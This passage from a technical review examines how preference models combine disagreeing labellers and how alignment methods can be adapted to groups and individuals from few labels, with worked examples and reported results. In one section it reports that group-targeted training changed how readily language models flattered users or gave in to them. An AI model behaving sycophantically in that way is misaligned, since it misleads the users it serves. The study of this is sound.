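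Each agent represented one person, but these differences gave some people more weight than others, much as unequal workloads did on Anthropic's panel. Someone who learns which instructions work could exploit these differences, and 80% of the human participants said they were moderately or extremely worried about this kind of manipulation. Anthis and colleagues suggest limiting how often each agent may speak, but they have not tested whether that would make influence more equal.

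## What one pooled model does with disagreement

A preference model fitted to a panel's labels can misstate what the target population thinks, even if recruitment and weighting make those labels match the population exactly. The model has to combine many people's rankings into one, as a voting rule does, and the Bradley–Terry formula amounts to a particular voting rule that the developer may never have considered.

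### How a majority's favourite comes second

Say 60% of people rank three responses in the order A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A. In a vote between two responses at a time, A beats B by 60 to 40 and beats C by the same margin. Now suppose labellers compare each pair equally often. A wins 60% of its comparisons. B wins 40% of those against A and all of those against C, which averages 70%. C wins 20%. The fitted preference model ranks B first:

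| | Share of people | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer A to B | 60% | 42% |
| Prefer A to C | 60% | 78% |
| Prefer B to C | 100% | 82% |

No single set of scores can match all three shares. The best fit makes each response's total predicted wins equal its actual total, and the response with the most wins gets the highest score. Here B scores 0.31 more than A. Without C, A would have scored 0.41 more than B. So including C, which nobody ranks first, reverses the order of A and B.

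*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that, in general, a Bradley–Terry fit with unlimited labels and pairs drawn uniformly at random ranks responses by their Borda count, which is the average share of people who prefer a response to an alternative. Borda count is usually calculated by awarding points for each position in a person's ranking. With two points for first place and one for second, A averages 1.2 points, B 1.4 and C 0.4. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that direct preference optimisation follows the same rule.

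There is a case for B, since nobody ranks it last, while 40% of people rank A last. But the result also depends on which candidates the developer offers and how often labellers see each pair. In the example, A would come first if labellers compared A with B more than twice as often as they compared either with C. Shirali and colleagues looked for this effect in 1,519 questions from Pew surveys, using scores estimated from the answers. With opinions unchanged, varying how often each option appeared in comparisons could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions and the top option for 136.

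Labellers can exploit the rule too. If just over a third of A's supporters falsely claimed to prefer C to B, A would come first. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that this gives labellers a reason to misreport their preferences.

It is less certain how closely a real system follows the Borda count. The survey *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) repeats a caution from Jessica Dai and Eve Fleisig that an election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model has a vast range of possible responses and changes as developers collect labels. A preference model also generalises from one prompt to another, so its errors on a given prompt may come from labels on other prompts.

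### Strong feelings and weak ones

A comparison records which response someone prefers but not how much the choice matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to American colleges. Most of its users come from well-off families and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college, but the poorer users need that information.

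Suppose mentioning the grant lowers the satisfaction of each of 80 richer students by one point and raises that of each of 20 poorer students by ten. Total satisfaction rises by 120 points, but the students vote 80 to 20 against mentioning it. If the poorer students gained only one point each, the total would fall by 60, but the labels would be identical. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average satisfaction from anonymous comparisons, no matter how many it is given. Shirali and colleagues extend this result to people who don't always make the same choice.

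A developer can look for places where pooling hides disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues train preference models to output a distribution of scores for each response, which is wide where labels conflict. They tried this on Anthropic's 2022 data, in which some labels recorded which response was more helpful and others which was more harmless. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful behaviour, a standard model trained on all the labels scored the harmful response higher 25% of the time. Scoring responses by the low end of their distributions reduced this to 13%, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. Such caution makes sense for safety, but on questions of taste or politics it would let a small group come close to vetoing any response it strongly disliked.

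### A 51–49 split

If 51% of people prefer a formal answer and 49% a casual one, a language model trained only to maximise the preference model's score will be formal every time. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that this outcome is also fragile. If 2% of people switched from preferring formal answers to casual ones, the model would be casual every time.

In practice, the penalty for drifting from the starting model weakens this effect. If the starting model gives each answer half the time, the trained model is formal with probability sigmoid(gap/τ). Here the gap is the difference in scores, ln(51/49) or about 0.04, and τ is the strength of the penalty. The model is formal 51% of the time when τ is 1, which matches the population's share, 60% when τ is 0.1, and 98% when τ is 0.01. A setting meant to limit drift therefore also affects how often the minority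 gets its preferred answer.

Losing one such vote may not matter much. But if the same 49% lose on every prompt, the system never answers as they would like, and majority rule becomes much harder to defend.

Another voting rule can fix the first problem without fixing this one. Nash learning from human feedback trains a language model to produce responses that no rival model would beat in a vote. In the three-response example, the trained model would give A, the majority's favourite. But Kim and colleagues note that such a model also gives the winning answer every time, even when the margin is tiny.

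### Protecting the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, train a separate preference model for each group of labellers. If the groups aren't known, an algorithm finds them by alternating between assigning people to groups and refitting each group's model. Training then looks for the language model that does best by whichever group it serves worst:

maximise the lowest value, over all groups g, of (average of r_g − τ·KL)

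Here r_g is the score from group g's preference model, and KL is the usual measure of drift. Suppose the 60% group scores A, B and C at 1, 0.5 and 0, and the 40% group scores B, C and A at 1, 0.5 and 0. Without the KL penalty, the best policy gives A a third of the time and B two-thirds of the time, so both groups average 0.67. Group size doesn't affect this result, which would be the same if the second group were 1% of the population.

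Comparing groups' scores is also difficult. Adding 1 to every score from the 40% group doesn't change its preferences, because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the gaps between scores, but it does change the best policy to giving A every time. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum of the groups' scores avoids this kind of arbitrariness. A developer could put all the groups on a common scale first, but the choice of scale would then help determine which group counts as worst off.

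Chakraborty and colleagues prove that a single pooled preference model cannot represent diverse preferences adequately, and they report that their method worked better with GPT-2 and a larger model, Tulu2-7B. *MPO* (2025), which proposes an alternative that needs less computation, lists two drawbacks of their method, unstable training and the computation needed to fit several preference models.

Small groups also supply few labels, which makes their preference models unreliable. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) repeated one of the experiments, in which a majority preferred positive film reviews and a minority preferred concise ones. The minority came close to parity only when it made up about 20% of the population, so the method was least dependable for the smallest groups, which most needed protection.

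Their remedy uses everyone's labels to learn a shared set of features that people might care about, and each group's own labels only to learn how much weight that group gives each feature. The aim is still to help the worst-off group. In their analysis, the main part of the error in a group's preference model shrinks with the square root of the total number of labels, rather than the number from that group. For a group that supplied 100 of 10,000 labels, this part of the error would be about ten times smaller than if it depended on the group's labels alone. This probably overstates the benefit for very small groups, because a group's feature weights can still be learned only from its own labels.

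Mukherjee and colleagues tested the method on film reviews, mathematical reasoning and dialogue, and reported win rates up to 20% higher than MaxMin-RLHF's. The gains were clearest when the minority was small. If two groups share no features, the method reduces to MaxMin-RLHF.

### Giving each side its share

Kim and colleagues want each response to appear about as often as people rank it first. In the example, A would appear 60% of the time, B 40% and C never. This is difficult because comparisons don't reveal first choices directly.

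Suppose half the population ranks A, B, C and the other half C, B, A. Every pair splits 50–50. The pairs would also split 50–50 if all six possible orders were equally common, but then a third of people would put B first, whereas nobody does in the original population. No method that uses only comparisons can tell the two populations apart.

Comparisons do set an upper limit. Everyone whose favourite is A prefers A to each of its rivals, so A's share of first choices cannot exceed the lowest share it wins against any rival. Call that limit u. Kim and colleagues give each response a probability in proportion to its limit:

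probability of response i = uᵢ / (sum of all the limits)

In the example, the limits are 0.6 for A, 0.4 for B and 0 for C, which add up to 1, so the rule gives exactly the right proportions. For the population that splits 50–50 on every pair, each limit is 0.5 and each response gets a third.

Each response is guaranteed to appear with a frequency of at least its share of first choices divided by the sum of the limits. If the limits add up to 1.5, that is two-thirds of that share. A developer can calculate the sum from the comparisons and so knows how strong the guarantee is. A group that makes up a share w of the population also cannot raise the frequency of its favourite response above (1 + w)/2 by misreporting its lower preferences. For a group of 40%, the maximum is 70%.

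Kim and colleagues tested the rule on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Standard RLHF recommended films that people preferred to a random one 78% of the time, but it never recommended some people's favourites. The proportional rule's recommendations were preferred only 60% of the time, but it recommended even the worst-served group's favourite about half as often as that film's share of first choices. An adjustable setting moves the rule between the two approaches.

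The evidence from language models is weaker, and none of the preference labels came from people. With a small Qwen model and synthetic preferences about colours, the proportional rule raised the worst-served group from 0% to 9% of its share. On ordinary prompts, with GPT-4.1 supplying the labels for groups defined by expertise, it raised that figure only from 13% to 14%. For groups defined by preferred style, it raised the figure from 38% to 50%.

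### A set of preference models

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single preference model with a weighted set of models, each with its own consistent ranking. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for any two responses, the weighted share of models that rank the first higher equals the share of people who prefer it. Error is the average squared difference between these two shares. For example, suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and everyone prefers B to C. A model that ranks A, B, C with a weight of 0.6 and one that ranks B, C, A with a weight of 0.4 are then perfectly calibrated.

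Halpern and colleagues prove that the set can be small. On the order of 1/ε models are enough to keep the error below ε, however many people there are. They also prove that a nearly calibrated set can leave out models that are far from almost everyone's views, with some loss of accuracy. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, even for a single prompt, so they build a set one model at a time. They train the first model to predict the share of people who prefer each response. They train each later model on the remaining errors, then readjust all the weights.

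The method doesn't require a record of who gave each label, but it does require several people's labels on the same comparison, so it can't be used on datasets such as PRISM, where each prompt had one judge. Halpern and colleagues used four datasets, three with human labels and one with labels generated by models. On prompts kept out of training, sets of two to four models had a lower error than any single model could achieve.

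This comparison makes the single model look worse than it has to be, because it treats the model as predicting that everyone will choose the higher-scoring response. When 70% of people prefer A, that prediction has a squared error of at least 0.09. A Bradley–Terry model can predict 70%, and a well-fitted one might come close to the true share on many pairs. Halpern and colleagues have a stronger argument about the next step, when training towards one model's scores discards the preferences of the other 30%.

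A developer can use the set to represent a population in three ways: show the answers that all the models favour, choose the model that suits a particular user, or draw a model at random according to the weights. But calibration on pairs doesn't guarantee the right proportions of first choices. Where every pair splits 50–50, a set containing all six rankings is perfectly calibrated, yet a random draw from it would give B a third of the time even if nobody ranked B first. Halpern and colleagues suggest asking people to rank more than two responses at once, which would supply some of the missing information. They also accept that on very sensitive questions a neutral answer or a refusal may be better than a random draw.

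### Aiming for the highest average

Shirali and colleagues think a single model should maximise the average of everyone's scores. They use three equally common types of reader to illustrate how this differs from the Borda count, which uses only how each reader ranks the options. The first type scores long summaries 4, medium ones 1 and short ones 0. The second scores short summaries 4, medium ones 1 and long ones 0. The third scores medium summaries 1 and the others 0. Long and short summaries both average 1.33 and medium ones average 1, but the Borda count favours medium summaries, even though no reader scores them above 1.

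Learning the average requires some information about the labellers. At a minimum, Shirali and colleagues need pairs of labels known to come from the same person, which let them estimate how much people's scores vary and partly correct direct preference optimisation. With a label from every type of person on every comparison, they can find the best policy exactly, given enough data. The method uses the fact that, under the Bradley–Terry formula,

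P(all prefer A) / P(all prefer B) = e^(sum of the types' score gaps)

So we can work out the total, and therefore the average, from the cases where everyone agrees. The cases where people disagree go unused. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any direct training method guaranteed to find the best policy must discard these cases.

The alternative is to fit a preference model to each type, average the scores and use them to relabel the data. This takes more computation but uses every label. In a test with three simulated types of people who preferred responses of different lengths, modelling the differences raised a preference model's agreement with the true average from 89.6% to 93.9%. The meaning of an average is less clear with real people. Bradley–Terry scores measure how consistently someone chooses, so a decisive person counts for more than a hesitant one who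 may care just as much.

### A test on survey answers

*APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) compares three ways of combining groups' scores during reinforcement learning: taking the average, using only the lowest, and a new compromise between the two. The compromise keeps a running average h of how well the model has served each group, and gives the group a weight proportional to e^((1 − h)/0.1). If two groups have averages of 0.7 and 0.8, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27. Badly served groups have more influence, but the others always keep some. Once the groups' scores are nearly equal, the method returns to a plain average.

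The researchers trained three small language models to predict how groups answer opinion surveys, using one survey of many countries and one of American demographic groups. On the international survey, a Gemma model trained on the average reached a mean similarity of 0.84 across countries and 0.81 for the worst-served country. Training on the lowest score produced almost the same figures, while APPA reached 0.86 and 0.84. APPA's largest gain came when the same model ranked the answers by popularity, with the worst-served country scoring 0.46, compared with 0.36 under averaging.

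APPA didn't always score highest. On the American survey, the smallest model averaged 0.82 when trained on the lowest group score and 0.78 with APPA. Surprisingly, training for the worst-served group also often failed to serve that group best. This is probably because learning from one group at a time made training less effective, so the result is only weak evidence about whether the aim itself is right.

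All these scores measure closeness to another model's predictions of how each group would answer. Srewa and colleagues used predictions because many countries had answers to only some of the questions. If the predictions oversimplify a group's views, APPA would learn the oversimplified views and still score well.

### Where the aims conflict

With the scores assumed earlier for the three-response example, each aim leads to a different policy:

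| Aim | A given | B given | 60% group's score | 40% group's score | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the majority | 100% | 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| Highest average | 0% | 100% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Help the worst-off group | 33% | 67% | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Proportional shares | 60% | 40% | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.64 |

No policy is best on every measure. Proportional shares leave the smaller group with 0.40, when it could have 0.67. The policy that helps the worst-off group gives the majority's favourite only a third of the time. Kim and colleagues prove that no rule can both guarantee every group some fraction of its share and always choose a response that wins all its pairwise votes. The two requirements conflict here because always giving A leaves B's supporters with nothing.

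The policy with the highest average also depends on the size of people's scores, which comparisons can't measure. If the 60% group gave B 0.1 instead of 0.5, always giving A would have the highest average, but every label would stay the same. Shirali and colleagues call the choice of aim a social and policy question, and accept that a policymaker might reasonably give disadvantaged people extra weight. They also advise against treating the trained model as a statement of what its users collectively want, even if it maximises the average.

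Sometimes a better response removes much of the conflict. If a fourth response scored 0.8 with both groups, always giving it would produce a higher average, and a higher score for the worst-off group, than anything in the table. A strictly proportional rule would never choose it, because it is nobody's favourite.

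## Adapting to a new group from a few labels

Protecting a group or giving it a proportional share of the responses requires knowing what its members prefer. A developer may have thousands of labels from some groups and only a few dozen from another. Few-shot adaptation uses the groups with many labels to learn which preferences tend to go together, then uses the few labels from the new group to estimate its other preferences.

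### Predicting the rest of a group's answers

The method called Group Preference Optimization (GPO) comes from a paper of the same name, *Group Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Dang and Grover, 2023). It leaves the language model unchanged and adds a small transformer, the type of neural network that language models also use. The transformer's only job is to predict a group's preferences. In the paper's tests, these were answers to survey questions, and training went as follows:

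1. The language model reads each question together with one of its possible answers and turns the pair into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text.
2. The researchers attach the share of a group that chose that answer.
3. A program picks a training group and randomly splits its questions into context, where the transformer sees the shares, and targets, where it doesn't.
4. The transformer predicts the hidden shares, and training adjusts its parameters to bring the predictions closer to the real ones.
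5. The program repeats this with other groups and other splits.

To adapt a trained model to a new group, a developer supplies the group's few known answers as context, and the model predicts the group's other answers without any change to its parameters.

Training maximises this average over groups g and context sizes m:

L = average of [log p(yₘ₊₁ | xₘ₊₁, C) + … + log p(yₙ | xₙ, C)]

Here x is an embedding, y is the group's share for it, n is the number of examples from the group, and C is the context, the first m pairs of x and y. The objective rewards the transformer for learning from context, because the same question has different correct answers for different groups. For example, if groups that oppose gun control also tend to oppose higher taxes, a new group's answer about guns helps to predict its answer about taxes.

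GPO predicts each target separately, and the order of the context examples makes no difference. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) points out that GPO's transformer turns embeddings into scores and does not generate text. To change what a chatbot says, a developer has to use those scores like any other preference model's, in best-of-N sampling or reinforcement learning.

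### The 2023 tests

Zhao and colleagues tested GPO on 22 American demographic groups, using 500 contentious questions from the survey dataset OpinionQA, and on 14 countries, using 2,554 questions from its international counterpart, GlobalOpinionQA. They trained GPO on 40%, 60% or 80% of the groups and tested it on the rest. They gave GPO 15 context examples from each new group when the language model was Alpaca 7B and 20 when it was Llama 2 13B.

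For the American groups, GPO's predictions had similarity scores 7.1% higher on average than the next-best method's. For the countries, they scored 8.4% higher on a related measure, used because the answer options often had no natural order. In both tests, putting the same examples into the language model's prompt gave worse results than not adapting the model. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the prompt's format was unlike anything in the models' training data. Fitting a separate preference model to each group's few examples also did badly, probably because it memorised them.

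Adding a description of the group didn't help either. With 80% of the American groups in training, GPO scored 0.946 from the examples alone and 0.926 with the description. The small transformer has no information about Hindus or people on low incomes beyond the survey answers it was given, so the description was of little use. This is reassuring in one respect, since the predictions came from a group's own answers and not from a stereotype.

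The heavy overlap among the 22 groups weakens the results as evidence about new groups. The groups include both Republicans and conservatives, and both Democrats and liberals, so a group left out of training could closely resemble one that was included. A group with an unfamiliar combination of opinions would be a harder test.

The "few examples" also require many people's answers, because each one is a share calculated from a whole survey sample. A developer who wanted 20 such shares and asked 50 people for each would need 1,000 labels, and each share would still have a standard error of up to seven percentage points.

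All the tests used multiple-choice questions in English. Zhao and colleagues describe how GPO could handle comparisons between long responses, but did not test this. Both language models are now several generations old, so the failure of prompting in 2023 is weak evidence of how well it would work today.

*Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment* (2026) trained BLOOM, a multilingual model, on preferences in several languages and then adapted it to French with 100 samples. Training it first on Romance languages such as Romanian and Italian gave no clear advantage over training it first on a mixture that included Vietnamese and Hindi. A preference model scored the results, so it isn't known whether French speakers would agree.

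### Whether choices alone are enough

A transformer may misjudge a new group even with unlimited labels. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) prove this in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* for a simplified one-layer transformer, which multiplies an average of the earlier choices by fixed numbers learned in training.

Suppose two groups differ only in how much weight they give to caution. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a group with a weight of 1 picks the cautious response 73% of the time, and a group with a weight of 4 picks it 98% of the time. If each cautious choice counts as +1 and each other choice as −1, the groups' averages are 0.46 and 0.96. The second group's weight is four times the first's, but its average is only about twice as large. Multiplying each average by 2.16 gives the right weight for the first group but underestimates the second's, predicting that it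 will pick the cautious response only 89% of the time.

Sun and colleagues propose recording how long people take to choose, since response time carries information about how strong a preference is. They report that adding response times improves adaptation on both simulated and human data. They describe the failure as a fundamental limit of binary labels, but the example suggests that the simplified transformer causes it. A standard logistic regression would recover the weight of 4 from the 98%. The proof doesn't show that GPO's six-layer transformer would fail in the same way.

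### Turning 500 labels into 50,000

Another approach is to use a few labels to produce many more. Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, do this with a language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Their pipeline has four stages:

1. Collect about 100 to 500 labelled pairs of responses from the target population.
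2. Run every response through the language model, record the activations from its middle layers, and train a probe to tell chosen responses from rejected ones. The probe is just a weighted sum of the activations, passed through the sigmoid function.
3. Apply the probe to both responses in each of up to 50,000 unlabelled pairs, and label the one with the higher score as preferred.
4. Train the language model on these new labels by direct preference optimisation or a similar method.

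The probes were right about 75–80% of the time on Nectar, a public preference dataset, but only 58–62% of the time on Anthropic's 2022 data. Galatolo and Beloucif note that people agree with one another barely more often than that on the Anthropic data, so there may have been little more to learn. When asked to judge the pairs directly, the language models did no better than guessing on the Anthropic data. On Nectar, the larger models were more accurate than the probes, and one reached 90%.

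With 500 human labels for each method, using a probe to extend them to more examples usually worked better than training on them directly. For a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, an AI judge preferred the probe-trained version 47% of the time and the directly trained version 29%, and the rest were ties. The probe also did better for three of the four smaller models, though for one of them the margin was only 0.4 points. Direct training overtook the probe once it had somewhere between 1,000 and 2,500 human labels, so by that measure the probe made 500 labels as useful as roughly two to five times that number.

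Galatolo and Beloucif make the larger claim that their method can compete with training on 50,000 original labels. Whether it can depends heavily on the training method. With direct preference optimisation, the models trained on the original labels won clearly. With a variant called IPO, the probe-trained models often won, and four people who compared a small sample of responses agreed with that result. But on the other two datasets, IPO models trained on random labels beat the probe-trained ones in all ten comparisons, so a win for the probe under IPO is poor evidence that its labels were good.

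The test closest to the method's purpose used PRISM participants aged 18 to 24 in Africa. The researchers trained a probe on 500 of this group's labels and used it to label all of PRISM's roughly 27,000 pairs. In six of eight configurations, a model trained on the probe's labels gave responses closer to those the group had chosen than a model trained directly on all the group's labels did. The researchers measured closeness by embedding similarity, which doesn't show whether young Africans liked the responses.

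In PRISM, chosen and rejected responses produced distinct activations in a model trained only to predict text, but the difference shrank or disappeared after the model's standard training to follow instructions and satisfy preferences. A developer adapting to an unusual group may therefore do better with activations from an earlier version of the model.

### When the probe spreads a panel's quirks

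The probe learns whatever separates chosen responses from rejected ones in the original labels. Some of its mistakes are roughly random and partly cancel out over 50,000 pairs, but mistakes that come from a quirk the labellers share do not. If the 500 labels come from people who like long answers more than the rest of their community does, the probe can favour length in every pair it labels, and the language model will learn to write long answers.

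This is most likely when the labels come from few people, or from people who are easy to reach. Copying a few people's pattern 50,000 times adds no information about anyone else. Galatolo and Beloucif warn that labels from a community's more accessible or vocal members would give the probe those members' biases.

Discarding the labels with the lowest probe confidence won't solve this, because the probe's confidence may be high for labels that reflect a quirk. In the researchers' tests, such filtering barely improved accuracy even for ordinary mistakes.

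### Choosing which labels to buy

Collecting the same number of labels from every group can still leave some groups worse served. Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, adapted four language models to 13 American groups, using equal amounts of data for the groups within each category, such as gender or income. Each group had at least 13,500 training pairs built from its most common survey answers, so this was not few-shot adaptation. Predictions improved for every group, but the gap between the best- and worst-served groups widened in all five categories, clearly so for politics, gender and marital status. Women gained about three times as much as men. The training also changed how readily the models flattered users or gave in to them, even on prompts with no information about the user's identity, and these changes differed by group.

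A developer might therefore spend its budget where labels would help most. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, consider a developer that has an AI model's guess at each person's label for every comparison and can afford to replace some guesses with real labels. They measure how well the data represent person i by

Uᵢ = 1 − average squared error of the labels held for person i

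A real label has no error. If the AI model gives a 90% chance that someone prefers A and they prefer B, the squared error is 0.81. The developer then chooses labels to maximise

J = sum of wᵢ × (Uᵢ + 0.5)^ρ / ρ

The weight wᵢ lets the developer favour a chosen group, and ρ sets how much extra attention goes to people the data represent badly. When ρ is 1, J depends only on the weighted average of the Uᵢ. When ρ is −5, a small improvement for someone whose Uᵢ is 0.7 counts about 2.5 times as much as the same improvement for someone whose Uᵢ is 0.9.

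The developer doesn't know the error of a guess until it buys the label, so it estimates the error using three other AI models. If the first model puts the chance of A at p and the others average q, the expected error is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². With p = 0.9 and q = 0.3, that is 0.57. If the others also average 0.9, it is only 0.09, and the money is better spent on a different label. The program buys the label that would raise J most, updates that person's score, and repeats until the budget runs out. Ding and colleagues prove that this gives the highest possible J on the estimated errors.

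They tested the method on datasets that already contained every label, revealing only the labels the method chose. The main tests used invented people with written profiles and AI-generated preferences, such as 77 African personas who each had 612 comparisons. The budget covered 20% of comparisons. Random choice raised the average U for the African personas from 81.9% to 85.5%, and the method raised it to 90.4%. Random choice therefore removed about a fifth of the error, as we would expect from labelling a fifth of the comparisons, and the method removed 47%. Across the four main sets of personas, the method's advantage over random choice was 4.7 to 4.9 points when everyone had equal weight and ρ was 1. With real survey answers from four American regions, the advantage was 4.1 to 4.6 points.

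When the researchers favoured a randomly chosen tenth of the personas by doubling its weight and set ρ to −5, that tenth scored 8 to 9.6 points higher than under random choice. The average for everyone fell by no more than 0.2 points compared with equal weights and ρ = 1. With ρ left at 1, the same doubling sent over a third of the budget to the favoured tenth and hurt everyone else more than it did with ρ at −5.

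The effects were much smaller after training. Models trained on the chosen labels achieved 75–86% of the average improvement from a full set of real labels. But in the two sets of personas where the researchers varied the priorities, the advantage over random choice could be as little as 0.4 points, and changing the priorities moved each measure by at most 0.13 points. A developer that buys more labels from a neglected group may not get a model that serves that group noticeably better.

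The method also depends on the AI models making different mistakes. Suppose all four models share a stereotype and put the chance that a devout user prefers the religious response at 95%, when the true chance is 20%. The expected error would be about 0.05, but the true error would be about 0.72. The program would therefore give low priority to the label that would expose the stereotype. Spending part of the budget on randomly chosen comparisons would give the developer some chance of discovering the mistake.

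### Who the few labels come from

All three methods assume that the people who provide labels are representative of the group. Suppose 60% of a group prefers cautious responses, but 90% of those who volunteer to label prefer them. A model that initially predicts 50% has a similarity score of 0.9 with the group. After adapting perfectly to the volunteers, it predicts 90%, and its score with the group falls to 0.7. If the developer tests it on more labels from the same kind of volunteers, it scores 1.0, so the test does not reveal that the model now represents the group less well.

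A developer with thousands of labels could weight the panel by age or religion. 100 labels are usually too few for that, so how well the panel represents the group depends mostly on which people the developer chooses. If the developer also needs to know how opinion divides within the group, as it does when using GPO, several members must judge the same comparison.

Labels on questions that every group answers alike can't show how a new group differs, so *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* left such questions out of its training data. But a set of only disputed questions could make the group look more distinctive than it is. The labels that Ding and colleagues' method collects have a similar drawback. They come disproportionately from cases where the AI models have low confidence in their answers, so a developer shouldn't reuse them as a random sample of the group's opinions.

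Even careful sampling can't make up for defining a group too broadly. "Africans aged 18 to 24" covers dozens of countries, and the young Africans in PRISM joined an online study conducted almost entirely in English. A model adapted to their labels might suit a student in Nairobi but not a farmer of the same age who speaks only Hausa.

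## Adapting to a new person from a few labels

Members of a group disagree, so a developer may want to adapt a model to each person. One person can rarely supply more than a few dozen labels, far too few to train a preference model. Most methods therefore use many people's labels to learn which differences between responses people care about, and use the new person's labels only to learn which of those differences matter to that person.

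How much adapting to a new person can help depends on why people disagree. Barreto and colleagues compare choosing a response before and after learning who will judge it. In the earlier example, 73 of 100 people choose response A. If those 73 firmly prefer A and the other 27 firmly prefer B, choosing beforehand can please at most 73% of them, while choosing afterwards can please everyone. If instead each person picks A 73% of the time, knowing who the judge is makes no difference.

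### Shared features and personal weights

The reward-feature model that Barreto and colleagues propose gives each response several scores instead of one. Each score measures a feature of the response, and a person's overall score is a weighted sum of them:

r_h(x, y) = φ(x, y) · w_h = φ₁w₁ + φ₂w₂ + … + φ_d w_d

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, φ(x, y) is the list of d feature scores, and w_h is person h's list of weights. A weight is positive if the person likes the feature and negative if they dislike it.

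Suppose the features are directness and warmth. Response A scores 2 on directness and 0 on warmth, while response B scores 1 and 2. A person with weights of 1 and −0.5 gives A an overall score of 2 and B a score of 0, so under the Bradley–Terry formula they pick A 88% of the time. A person with weights of 0.5 and 1 gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 2.5, so they pick A 18% of the time.

In training, a language model with d outputs learns the features from all the labellers' comparisons while the program fits each labeller's weights. Nobody has to name the features or explain their choices. To adapt to a new person, the developer freezes the features and fits only that person's weights. Mukherjee and colleagues divided the work the same way for groups.

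Fitting the weights is a logistic regression, a standard statistical method. Each of the newcomer's labels contributes this loss:

loss = −log sigmoid(w_h · [φ(preferred) − φ(rejected)])

Because the features are fixed, the expression in brackets is a list of known numbers, and the score gap is a weighted sum of them. This makes the loss convex in the weights. It curves upwards like a bowl, so a program that keeps moving downhill can't get stuck at a low point that isn't the lowest. Learning the features and weights together is harder because the model multiplies one unknown by another. For example, doubling every feature score and halving every weight gives the same predictions.

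Although the problem is convex, ten labels are usually too few to determine the weights for 32 features, because many different sets of weights will fit all ten labels perfectly. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula and adds a penalty for large weights, which favours the more moderate of these solutions. Too few features can't capture how people differ, but Barreto and colleagues warn that with too many, the model may become a separate preference model for each labeller and learn little that applies to anyone else.

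### Tests on synthetic people

Barreto and colleagues tested the model on synthetic people. They wrote programs to measure 13 properties of a response, such as its length, its number of adverbs and how many of its words are synonyms of words in the prompt. Each synthetic person liked or disliked each property, which allows 8,192 different people. Each person always chose the response with the higher total.

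In the standard set-up, 60 of these people labelled comparisons from UltraFeedback, a public dataset with about 61,000 training examples. Each had a 70% chance of liking any given property. The reward-feature model, built on a small Gemma model from Google, had no access to the 13 properties and had to learn its own features. The researchers then drew 500 held-out people in the same way and predicted their choices on new prompts. With 32 learned features, the results were:

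| Labels from the new person | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 30 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices predicted correctly | 54.8% | 57.5% | 58.9% | 70.5% | 76.6% | 79.0% |

A preference model that ignored who gave each label was right 62.6% of the time. Adapting to a person was more accurate than this once they had given ten labels, but less accurate with five or fewer. Starting each new person with the average labeller's weights, and adjusting them only as labels accumulate, would probably reduce that early loss of accuracy.

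Refitting the final layer of the ordinary model to each person's ten labels raised its accuracy only to 62.9%. This suggests that the gain came from treating labellers separately while learning the features. The ordinary model averages everyone's preferences during training and loses much of the information that distinguishes one person from another.

The researchers also gave Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o ten of a person's labelled comparisons in the prompt and asked them to predict the person's next choice. Both performed close to chance. Barreto and colleagues suspect that the models ignored the examples and relied on their own idea of a good response, which has little to do with traits such as adverb use. When the synthetic person instead cared only about helpfulness, as scored by GPT-4, Gemini was right 63% of the time without examples and 62% with ten. Both language models date from 2024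 and most of the synthetic tastes were odd, so these results are weak evidence about how well a current model would infer a real person's tastes from a prompt.

Synthetic people are also easier to model than real ones because they never contradict themselves and their tastes don't change with the topic. The held-out people came from the same distribution as the labellers, which is seldom true when a developer hires contractors and then adapts to users. In one additional test, the labellers and newcomers differed in how likely they were to like each property. Both models became less accurate, though the ordinary one lost much more accuracy. But everyone still judged responses by the same 13 properties, so no newcomer cared about something that hadn't affected the labellers' choices.

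In a test somewhat closer to real use, the researchers replaced the synthetic people with existing preference models, eight for one dataset and ten for another. They trained on all but one of these models and adapted to the last with 50 labels. The reward-feature model matched or beat the ordinary model in most cases. The preference models used as substitutes had learned from human labels, but each represented an average of many people rather than an individual.

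### A newcomer the features cannot describe

This approach fails mainly when the panel's labels don't reflect a difference that matters to the newcomer. Suppose everyone on the panel values directness and warmth equally, though some care about both more strongly than others do. A single feature, the sum of directness and warmth, then explains every label, so learning a second feature would not improve the fit during training.

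Suppose a newcomer likes directness and dislikes warmth equally strongly. Let D be how much more direct the first of two responses is than the second, and W how much warmer it is. The newcomer prefers the first response when D − W is positive, but the adapted model can use only D + W, multiplied by a fitted weight.

If D and W are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and the same variance, then

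covariance of (D + W) and (D − W) = variance of D − variance of W = 0

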